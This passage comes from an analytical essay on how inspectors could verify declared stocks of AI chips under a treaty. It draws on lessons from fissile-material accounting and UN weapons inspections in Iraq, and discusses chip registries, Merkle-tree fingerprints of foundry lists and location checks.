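| Uranium at 20 per cent | 22.9 |
| Weapon-grade uranium, 90 per cent | 27.3 |

One sample can't distinguish a little weapon-grade uranium from about 280 times as much reactor fuel, but samples from several points in the plant can. The method is promising for centrifuge plants, though the samples did not come from a real one. Most existing weapon-grade uranium came from older gaseous-diffusion plants, which ran at higher pressure. The researchers say only that the method might work for those plants, so it is unlikely to remove much of the 120 tonnes soon.

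AI chips last for a much shorter time than fissile material, but estimates of how long differ. Epoch AI estimates several years, calls the exact figures "a matter of controversy", and thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service. Part of the dispute is about economics rather than wear, because a chip that works perfectly can still be uneconomic to run if a newer one does far more with the same electricity. Large cloud companies spread the cost of servers over about five to six years in their accounts. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that this inflates their profits, because Nvidia's product cycle is only two to three years.

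Physical failure appears to be slower. The American supercomputing centre described earlier replaced 0.45 per cent of its chips a year. At that rate, fewer than 5 per cent would fail in a decade, although the rate could rise as the chips age. A state with a secret stock would not care whether its chips were profitable, and chips left in crates would hardly wear. The depreciation periods in company accounts are therefore a poor guide to how long hidden chips would remain useful.

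### How growth shrinks an old error

So far this has hardly mattered, because old chips quickly become a small part of the total. If the stock doubles every T months, then t months ago it was 2^(−t/T) times its present size. Everything else is newer, so

**share of the stock made in the last t months = 1 − 2^(−t/T)**

Epoch AI earlier calculated that the stock had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubled about every seven months. At that rate, about 91 per cent of the chips in use would be less than two years old (1 − 2^(−24/7) ≈ 0.91). If a company hid 3 per cent of the stock and then hid no more, the hidden chips would make up about 0.3 per cent of the total after two years (3 × 0.093 ≈ 0.3).

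Growth has since slowed. The 2.5-fold yearly rise in quarterly sales mentioned earlier amounts to a doubling every nine months, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an Epoch AI analysis from October 2026. In 2023 the increase was roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, called Rubin. Longer doubling times make an old error last longer:

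| Doubling time | Stock made in the last 24 months | Hidden 3 per cent after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 91 per cent | 0.3 per cent |
| 9 months | 84 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| 12 months | 75 per cent | 0.75 per cent |
| 24 months | 50 per cent | 1.5 per cent |

The nine-month figure describes new sales, but the result is nearly the same for the whole stock. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock would rise from about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to around 133 million two years later. The original 20 million would then be 15 per cent of the stock, and a hidden 600,000 would be just under 0.5 per cent.

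H100-equivalents may exaggerate the importance of old chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares raw computing power with the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on factors such as memory. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year, while the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips do this work better than one would predict from their operation counts. After two more years of growth at the higher rate, a hidden 3 per cent would shrink to about 0.14 per cent of the world's capacity to run agents.

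The declared stock of civilian plutonium grows by little more than 1 per cent a year, so a hidden tonne would be almost the same share of the total two years later. By contrast, a register of new chip production that began today would cover about 84 per cent of the chip stock by late 2028, even if nobody reconstructed past production.

### Why a small hidden stock may still matter

Hidden chips lose importance in this way only if their share of the total is what matters. The number of hidden chips does not fall, and better algorithms let them do more each year. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms tripled what each chip could do every year. After two years, 600,000 hidden H100-equivalents could do what 5.4 million can do today. Their share would still fall to 0.5 per cent, because the declared chips would benefit from the same algorithms. The falling share is reassuring if the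 danger is that one country gets ahead of the others, but not if the danger is that anyone trains a sufficiently capable model, which is what the draft treaty aims to prevent. The draft therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as chips.

New evidence on this progress comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first main stage of its training. In November 2026, OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample from its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

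Not all of this would help someone with a fixed number of chips, because loss also falls when a company trains with more computing power. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a user of the forum LessWrong, argues, without claiming proof, that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then solved its problems, so that two years of research and a large amount of unused computing power took effect together. If this is right, part of the improvement came from extra chips, and the backlog of research could produce such a jump only once.

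The earlier, slower trend is no better a measure of algorithmic progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining loss, although they are almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later stages of training that pretraining loss does not measure. Mowshowitz also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact in the graph, and that OpenAI admits its sample of text is small. The figures support the view that hidden chips will become more useful, but we can't tell from them how quickly.

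OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on their models. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's models, which also falls. He warned, however, that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Unlike a limit on chips, it would account for better algorithms. But it depends on developers measuring their own models, and someone training in secret would report nothing.

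A small hidden stock of chips may gain less from new algorithms than a large stock would. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In his invented example, one technique makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. The larger run would take more than three years on a hundred H100s but under five hours on 600,000 H100-equivalents used together, so the need for large runs would hold back an owner with only a few racks much more than one with the larger stock.

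An agreement could also stop the growth that makes old errors matter less. If production ended on the day of signing, a hidden 3 per cent would remain 3 per cent, and chip lifetimes would matter far more. The draft treaty's halt on developing superintelligence could last for decades, and declared chips in constant use would probably wear out before hidden ones in storage. If half of the declared chips failed and nobody replaced them, the hidden share would rise from 3 to almost 6 per cent.

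Restrictions on the declared chips would have a larger effect on how much an error matters. Suppose inspectors monitored 50 million H100-equivalents and ensured that nobody used them for prohibited training. A secret data centre with another 500,000 would hold only about 1 per cent of the world's stock, but all of the capacity available for prohibited training. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, in a little over two days. Nuclear disarmament has the same difficulty. Ten hidden warheads would hardly matter while Russia and the United States have thousands, but they would matter a great deal if everyone else had none.

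## Securing and combining records so that a declaration can be checked

In Iraq in the 1990s, United Nations inspectors had to check the weapons declarations of a government that was hiding things from them. Foreign suppliers' records helped them twice, once with missiles that had serial numbers and once with a bulk powder that had none. The case also shows how a gap in the records can mislead inspectors.

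### Soviet records and Iraq's missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any ballistic missile with a range above 150 km. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to make sure that Iraq complied. Iraq declared 48 missiles and destroyed them under supervision. In March 1992 it admitted that it had withheld another 85 and destroyed them in secret the previous year. Inspectors then had to work out whether Iraq had more missiles.

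They could do so because Iraq had bought the missiles abroad. The Soviet Union had delivered 819 Scuds, and the supplier gave the inspectors its delivery data and the serial numbers of engines and other parts. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) calls this information essential and sets out what happened to all 819:

| Fate of the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
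| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some firings |
| Used in tests | 69 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of some tests |
| Fired in the Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, with independent confirmation of nearly all firings |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | 48 | Inspectors watched |
| Destroyed by Iraq in secret | 85 | Iraqi documents and the remains of 83 engines |

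In November 1997 the commission's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 missiles were "effectively accounted for". *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), published by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, credits this result to digging up missile remains and comparing their serial numbers with the supplier's. That explanation applies only to the 83 engines. For the 686 missiles that Iraq said it had used, 84 per cent of the total, the evidence was Iraq's own paperwork and whatever outsiders had seen of the firings. The supplier's data prevented Iraq from understating how many missiles it had received, but could not show whether it had overstated how many it fired.

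The inspectors could not have worked out the total from the serial numbers alone. The 45 missiles delivered in 1974 had numbers from 742504 to 742699, a spread of 195 with many gaps. The formula described earlier for German tanks, for a series that doesn't start at 1, would give an estimate of about 203 missiles, more than four times the actual number. The missing numbers may have belonged to missiles that went to other customers. AI chips from one production run also go to many buyers, so only the seller's list shows how many each received.

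The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, recovered an Iraqi ledger that listed all 819 missiles by serial number. Iraq had reportedly never shown it to the UN. Iraq seems to have based its declaration about its secret destruction of missiles on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and other witnesses, a method the group considered prone to error.

Even with the ledger, three missiles remained unexplained. Engineers had apparently put one missile's engine into a second missile for a test flight in December 1990, but a diary recorded the test under the number of the second missile's original engine. That original engine was later found, unfired, among the missiles Iraq had destroyed. The other two cases involved parts that someone had seen in the debris in 1992 but nobody could find in 1996, one of them with a partly illegible number. A repair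 shop that moves AI chips between boards could cause the same confusion as the engine swap if a registry tracked only the boards.

The supplier's list did not cover missiles that Iraq might have built itself. An inventory that Iraq handed over in 1995 mentioned seven of these. Inspectors found no remains of them, and in 1999 they still could not say what the seven had been or whether Iraq had destroyed them. Chips from a closed supply chain pose the same problem, because no outside supplier has a list of them.

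### The growth media

Iraq also denied having made biological weapons, but its purchases of growth media, the nutrient powders in which laboratories grow bacteria, suggested that it had. According to the United Nations (1995), an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39,000 kg in 1988, supposedly for hospital laboratories. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the purchase would have lasted them about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the powder for only four to five years.

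The packaging was also wrong for a hospital. Opened media spoil quickly, so diagnostic laboratories normally buy packages of 0.1 to 1 kg, but Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kg. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing powder to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. By this account, none had gone to a region without riots. Iraq first produced documents to support the story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

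UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities* explains that inspectors identified one supplier from the original packaging of materials they found in Iraq. The supplier then told them what types and quantities it had sold. JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that UNSCOM wrote to several governments in December 1994 to ask about such sales, and that Israel provided copies of records of 10 tons sold by the British company Oxoid. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents at its Al Hakam plant. It did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen the programme, defected to Jordan.

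In September 1991 inspectors took samples from equipment at Al Hakam, and a laboratory found no biological agents in them. According to UNMOVIC, foreign intelligence had never named the plant as a suspected site, although Iraq had declared it as a civilian one. Sales records therefore revealed a programme that both sampling and intelligence had missed. This differs from the nuclear cases in which the IAEA learned of hidden sites mainly from intelligence agencies.

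Iraq could not have destroyed all the records because many people abroad had copies. More than 200 foreign suppliers had provided important goods for its banned programmes, using about 80 branches of foreign banks and dozens of shipping companies. Iraq had made the trail harder to follow by using brokers, front companies and false end-user certificates, in which a buyer states where goods will go. Inspectors still followed it through shipping marks, bank account codes and interviews with everyone from senior managers to truck drivers.

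The inspectors in Iraq also benefited from not revealing what they knew. Iraq knew that some suppliers had talked, but not which ones or how much they had said, so it often declared suppliers that the inspectors had never heard of. Inspectors of AI chips could do the same by asking a company for its declaration before showing it any figures from the foundry or memory makers. Otherwise, the company could write its declaration to match those figures.

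### When the missing items no longer exist

The missing growth media pointed to a real weapons programme, but many other gaps in Iraq's accounts did not mean that it still had a stock of weapons. In July 1998 an inspector found a document suggesting that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. If so, thousands of bombs might still exist. Inspectors also could not account for the remains of about 50 conventional missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, or for more than 500 tonnes of missile fuel.

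After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found only a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. UNMOVIC found some evidence that Iraq had made more biological agents than it declared, but Iraq appeared to have destroyed all of them that year too. Because Iraq had disposed of the weapons in secret and kept poor records, it could not prove afterwards that it had done so.

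Inspectors had good reasons to keep looking, because Iraq had repeatedly lied to them and some missing items would still have been dangerous. Iraq said it had "lost" 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas and that the contents would have decayed. But when inspectors recovered a dozen mustard shells at a former storage site in 1997 and 1998, the gas was still 94 to 97 per cent pure.

A discrepancy is strong evidence of a hidden stock only if an honest party would be unlikely to have one. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, expresses this as

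**odds after the discrepancy = odds before × (chance of it if there is a hidden stock ÷ chance of it if there is none)**

Suppose inspectors start by putting the chance that a company is hiding chips at 50 per cent, and that a company hiding chips would certainly show a gap of the size they find. If half of all honest companies would show the same gap because they keep poor scrapping records, the chance that this company is hiding chips rises to 67 per cent. If only one honest company in 100 would show it, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Iraq's missing warheads were closer to the first case, while its growth media resembled the second, since no hospital service would plausibly buy a 195-year supply by mistake.

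The inspectors and Iraq also disagreed about who had the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM must declare it disarmed unless the commission could show that Iraq still had banned items. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the most important information, so reversing the burden would likely lead to a serious mistake. The refusal was reasonable, but it left Iraq trying to prove that something did not exist after destroying much of the evidence. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". An agreement on chips would need to settle in advance what counts as an adequate explanation for a missing chip, particularly one scrapped before anyone had to keep records.

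### Combining evidence about a reactor

Inspectors in Iraq compared their sources two at a time, for example by checking a serial number against a delivery list. Göttsche's *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories* (2024) proposes a single calculation that combines all the sources, including the state's declaration, operating records, waste measurements and reactor simulations. A state might falsify one of these convincingly, but making false versions of all of them agree would be much harder.

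Göttsche tests the idea on an imaginary state that declares one period of reactor operation and hides another. Both periods leave waste from reprocessing in the same tank:

| | Declared campaign | Hidden campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Time since production | 10 years | 30 years |
| Energy drawn from the fuel, in megawatt-days per kg | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of plutonium-239 in the plutonium | 92 per cent | 96 per cent |
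| Share of the mixed waste | 40 per cent | 60 per cent |

The hidden campaign made the better weapons material. Inspectors measure five isotopes in the mixed waste, each with a 5 per cent error, and have to work out five unknowns: the age of each campaign, the energy drawn from each batch of fuel, and the share of the waste from each.

This is possible because some of the isotopes are stable and the others decay at different rates. The amounts of the stable ones, molybdenum-95 and neodymium-142, depend on how the reactor ran and not on when. Europium-154 has a half-life of about 8.6 years, so about 45 per cent of it is left after 10 years and 9 per cent after 30. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so about 79 per cent is left after 10 years and 50 per cent after 30. A mixture of old and young waste therefore contains different proportions of these isotopes from waste of a single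 age.

A reactor simulation can calculate what waste a given history would leave, but inspectors have the waste and want the history. The method therefore tries thousands of possible histories, simulates the waste from each and favours those that match the measurements. In symbols,

**p(history | waste) ∝ p(waste | history) × p(history)**

The last term is the prior, or how likely each history seemed before anyone measured the waste. A state's declaration enters the calculation through the prior.

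Göttsche ran the analysis twice, with 40,000 simulated histories each time. The first run did not use the declaration and allowed any age up to 50 years and any energy up to 3 megawatt-days per kg. The second assumed that the state had described its declared campaign truthfully, and limited that campaign to an age of 9 to 11 years and an energy of 1.7 to 1.9 megawatt-days per kg. Both runs found the hidden campaign and recovered its age and energy correctly. Using the declaration reduced the uncertainty about the hidden campaign by roughly 30 to 50 per cent, so even an incomplete declaration can help inspectors find what it leaves out.

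The test was easy, as Göttsche acknowledges by calling it a feasibility study. The "measured" waste came from a simulation, and the calculation assumed two campaigns. Real inspectors would have to compare explanations with different numbers of campaigns, and a real tank may contain waste from dozens. If the declared part were false, the second run's narrow prior would push the calculation towards a wrong answer, so the first run is worth doing too. With the few isotopes that the IAEA measured in North Korea's waste, the method could not have found all five numbers.

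### The same procedure for chips

For chips, the unknown history is how many chips a company made, how many it sold and where they went. For each possible history, a model could calculate how many wafers, how many memory stacks and how much revenue the records should show, and how many chips should be at the sites that inspectors visit. Epoch AI's comparison of chip sales with packaging capacity already does part of this.

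Suppose a designer declares that it made 5 million chips and sold them all, and inspectors obtain these invented figures:

| Evidence | Calculation | Chips | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry's wafer invoices | 100,000 wafers × 56 good dies | 5.6 million made | 10 per cent |
| Memory makers' invoices | 44.8 million stacks ÷ 8 per chip | 5.6 million made | 5 per cent |
| Designer's revenue | $125 billion ÷ $25,000 | 5.0 million sold | 8 per cent |
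| Inspected sites and scrapping records | Sampling | 5.0 million delivered | 3 per cent |

Averaging all four estimates, weighted by precision, would give about 5.14 million, which looks close to the declaration but hides the disagreement among them. The wafers and memory show how many chips the company made, while the revenue and sites show how many reached customers, so the model has to estimate the two numbers separately.

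If the errors are independent, the first two sources together imply that 5.6 million chips were made, with an error of about 250,000. The other two imply that 5.0 million were delivered, with an error of about 140,000. The difference is 600,000, with an error of √(250,000² + 140,000²) ≈ 290,000. A gap about twice its error is suspicious but well short of proof.

Inspectors would then look for explanations and add each one to the model. If they counted 500,000 unsold chips in the company's warehouse, only 100,000 would remain unexplained, much less than the error. If instead the packaging firm had spoiled 5 per cent of the chips it assembled, wasting a die and its memory each time, both production estimates would fall to 5.32 million and the gap to 320,000. The wafer and memory estimates agree in this example partly because both leave out that loss, so the model would have to treat their errors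 as linked.

As in the reactor test, inspectors should run the calculation with and without the declaration. They could also use the calculation to decide what to check next. In this example, the memory figure is twice as precise as the wafer figure, so a better count of good dies would narrow the gap less than they might expect. An audit of the packaging firm's losses would be more useful because it could correct both figures.

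### Keeping the records

These calculations need records that still exist and that nobody has altered. In *Document-Based Nuclear Archaeology*, Reistad, Glaser and colleagues (2022) tested how well a nuclear facility's records survive, using JEEP II, a small Norwegian research reactor that ran from 1966 to 2018. Its operators kept every handwritten logbook. Machines also continuously drew sensor readings on rolls of paper, typically about 700 metres a year, but only about 75 rolls survived, from 2008 to 2013. The shelves were labelled with an instruction to discard the rolls after five years.

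The researchers could check one surviving record against another. For 6 February 2010, they had water temperatures on paper and radiation readings in a digital file, from independent sensors. Both showed the reactor shutting down six times that day. From such data they calculated that it had run for the equivalent of 4.68 full-power days that week, or 9.36 megawatt-days at its power of 2 megawatts. A forger would have had to change both records in the same way, along with the logbook in which operators copied the readings by hand at least once an hour.

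Old paper is harder to authenticate than Fetter suggested. Reistad and colleagues report that laboratories generally find it difficult to date paper directly over a few decades, and a forger could use blank sheets left over from the right period. Ink is often more informative. Specialists can also detect the dents that writing leaves on the sheets underneath, up to seven layers down and in documents up to 60 years old, which helps to show the order in which someone filled a logbook. These methods don't help if a state says that its records burned, and the researchers wonder why anyone would forge records when it is much easier to claim to have lost them.

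Digital files need a different kind of protection. For one week's file, the researchers published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single character produces a different code, so anyone can later check that the file is the same one the researchers saw in July 2021. But the hash can't show whether someone changed the file between 2010 and 2021.

Records also become harder to interpret when the staff who understand them leave. At JEEP II, one experienced employee explained entries that the researchers would otherwise have struggled to interpret. Interpreting chip identifiers and test logs could also depend on experienced staff, since Nvidia and TSMC do not publish the formats. If the engineers who designed a numbering scheme retire without documenting it, even a complete list of numbers may be hard to match to particular products.

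Chip records are mostly digital and recent, but companies may discard them once they no longer have a business reason to keep them. American export rules generally require exporters to keep their records for five years, so a company that exported an H100 in early 2023 could lawfully discard the paperwork in early 2028. A foundry uses its test logs to trace faults and has less use for them once customers have replaced the chips. The designer, foundry and memory makers will probably survive, along with their accounts. Inspectors would need the records of small resellers and cloud companies to trace diversion, but these are the weakest, because such companies may close or may never have kept proper books.

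Insiders are a further risk. People with access to a company's equipment could set up dummy servers, as alleged in the Supermicro case, and a database administrator could change the matching entries. Governments could reduce all these risks cheaply by asking companies now to keep their chip records past the usual limits and to deposit hashes of them with someone else.

### A public fingerprint of the foundry's list

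The blogger nacicankaya's proposal that TSMC publish a fingerprint of its list of chip identifiers applies the same idea on a larger scale. TSMC could publish one hash of the whole list, but anyone who wanted to check a single chip would then need to see every identifier. A Merkle tree avoids this. The foundry calculates a hash for each identifier, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, called the root, remains. For four chips A, B, C and D, with h standing for the hash calculation,

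**root = h( h( h(A), h(B) ), h( h(C), h(D) ) )**

The foundry publishes only the root. Suppose an inspector later reads the identifier of chip C. The foundry gives the inspector h(D) and the combined hash of A and B. The inspector calculates h(C) from the identifier, combines it with these two values and checks that the result matches the published root. A match shows that C was on the list when the foundry published the root, without revealing any other identifier to the inspector.

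Each doubling of the list adds one hash to this proof. A list of 10 million chips needs 24 hashes, or 768 bytes if each is 32 bytes. The foundry could not later add, remove or change an entry without changing the root.

The main objection is that a foundry could leave chips off the list before publishing it. The tree would then preserve a false list. Inspectors could discover the omission only by finding an unlisted chip, which they could not do if all the unlisted chips were in a hidden warehouse.

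The root also doesn't show how many chips are on the list. In a variant of the tree, each joined pair carries a count of the chips below it, so the root comes with a total. A reconstruction needs that total, but a foundry's customers may regard it as a trade secret, especially if the foundry publishes a new root every month and rivals can track the customers' sales. The foundry could give the total to inspectors in confidence and publish a hash of it, which would prevent the foundry from changing the total later.

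Individual proofs can leak information too. An identifier made from a lot, wafer and position has a limited number of plausible values, so a rival who obtained a neighbouring chip's hash could try them all until one matched. The foundry can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each identifier before hashing it. It would then have to store the random numbers as carefully as the list itself, because nobody could check a chip without them.

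### Registries, monitored fabs and location checks

The foundry's list ends when a chip leaves the factory. A registry would continue it by recording each chip's owner and location and requiring an update whenever someone sold, moved or scrapped the chip. Its weakness is that owners would report these changes themselves. There is again a precedent in Iraq, where from 1996 both Iraq and the governments of its suppliers had to notify the UN of certain goods before shipment, and inspectors checked the goods on arrival and in use. UNMOVIC considered the system efficient while inspectors were in Iraq, though they noticed some purchases made outside it.

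The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998. Suppliers' governments continued to send notifications, but Iraq stopped sending its own. Over the next four years, it imported at least 380 missile engines through a chain of trading companies. A chip registry without inspections would probably fail in the same way, recording legal trade but missing smuggled chips.

A registry would also be a valuable target for spies, since it would show where each company and country was building up computing power. UNMOVIC found that governments shared their most sensitive trade data only once they had seen that inspectors could keep it secret. Its predecessor, UNSCOM, relied mostly on staff whom governments lent and paid, which led to a strong perception that the United States influenced it. China would be unlikely to give its chip records to a registry with that reputation. The registry could hold encrypted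 entries and open only those that inspectors select, but both sides would still need to trust whoever held the keys.

By monitoring fabs, inspectors could check whether the list is complete while the chips are being made. They could count wafers entering and leaving the production line, in person or with cameras, and compare the count with the identifiers that the foundry adds to its list. A foundry would not want foreign inspectors near its machines, because its secret methods are worth billions of dollars. The inspectors could instead stand at the exit, or at the packaging plant, where AI chips are easier to recognize by their memory stacks.

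Another difficulty is that AI chips share production lines with other products. At Al Dawrah, Iraq made botulinum toxin in a vaccine plant that a foreign company had built for legitimate use. Inspectors who visited between 1991 and 1995 saw that the plant could produce biological agents, but they found no changes to its design and concluded that it was civilian. A fab's design would not show whether it had made AI chips either, so inspectors would have to identify the dies as well as count the wafers. An agreement would also need to cover every fab capable of making AI chips, including SMIC's.

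Location checks address what happens after the sale. A computer at a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, so the time for the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

**maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 500 km away. A slow reply proves little, because congestion or the owner could have delayed it. The owner cannot make the chip seem closer than it is without copying its key or finding a faster route for the signal. Several computers in different places can narrow the area, but not by enough to distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border.

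The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips. As introduced, it gives the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on these chips before export, and it requires exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. Critics worry that any remote access to a chip could become a back door for hackers or governments, and that foreign customers would buy elsewhere. The checks also work only when a chip is switched on and connected. A chip in a crate, or on a network that its owner had cut off from the internet, would not respond, and the lack of a response would not show where the chip was.

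### Trusting the foundry, and chips already made

All these schemes depend heavily on TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and is under pressure from several governments. The United States has already forced it to stop supplying Huawei. Chinese negotiators might reasonably suspect that TSMC would omit chips made for American companies from its list if Washington asked. American negotiators would have the same doubts about a list from SMIC.

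Other companies in the supply chain could make this kind of cheating harder by publishing fingerprints of their own records at the same time. If TSMC omitted a million chips, the memory makers' records might still show 8 million stacks with no matching processors, and the packaging firms' records would show the assembly. A government would have to persuade companies in several countries to leave out the same chips before any of them had published. The Chinese government might have to give only one order to companies in China, so their fingerprints would mostly protect against later changes to the records.

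Political pressure could also lead a foundry to withhold its list, which would make the published root useless. To guard against this, the foundry could deposit encrypted copies in several countries and split the key so that no single government could open the copies or block access to them.

For chips made before any scheme began, a fingerprint published today cannot show whether someone altered the list last year. The Soviet missile records were convincing partly because the supplier had made them to track its deliveries, long before UN inspectors needed them. Chip companies' existing lists have the same advantage until an agreement limits chip ownership, so a fingerprint is more useful the sooner a company publishes it.

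Some old chips will be missing from every list because a company lost its files or never recorded the sale. Owners could register these during an amnesty, and inspectors could add others as they found them. Even when a reseller has closed and its records are lost, inspectors could look up a chip's identifier on the foundry's list to find which designer ordered it, and the designer's invoices might identify the first buyer.
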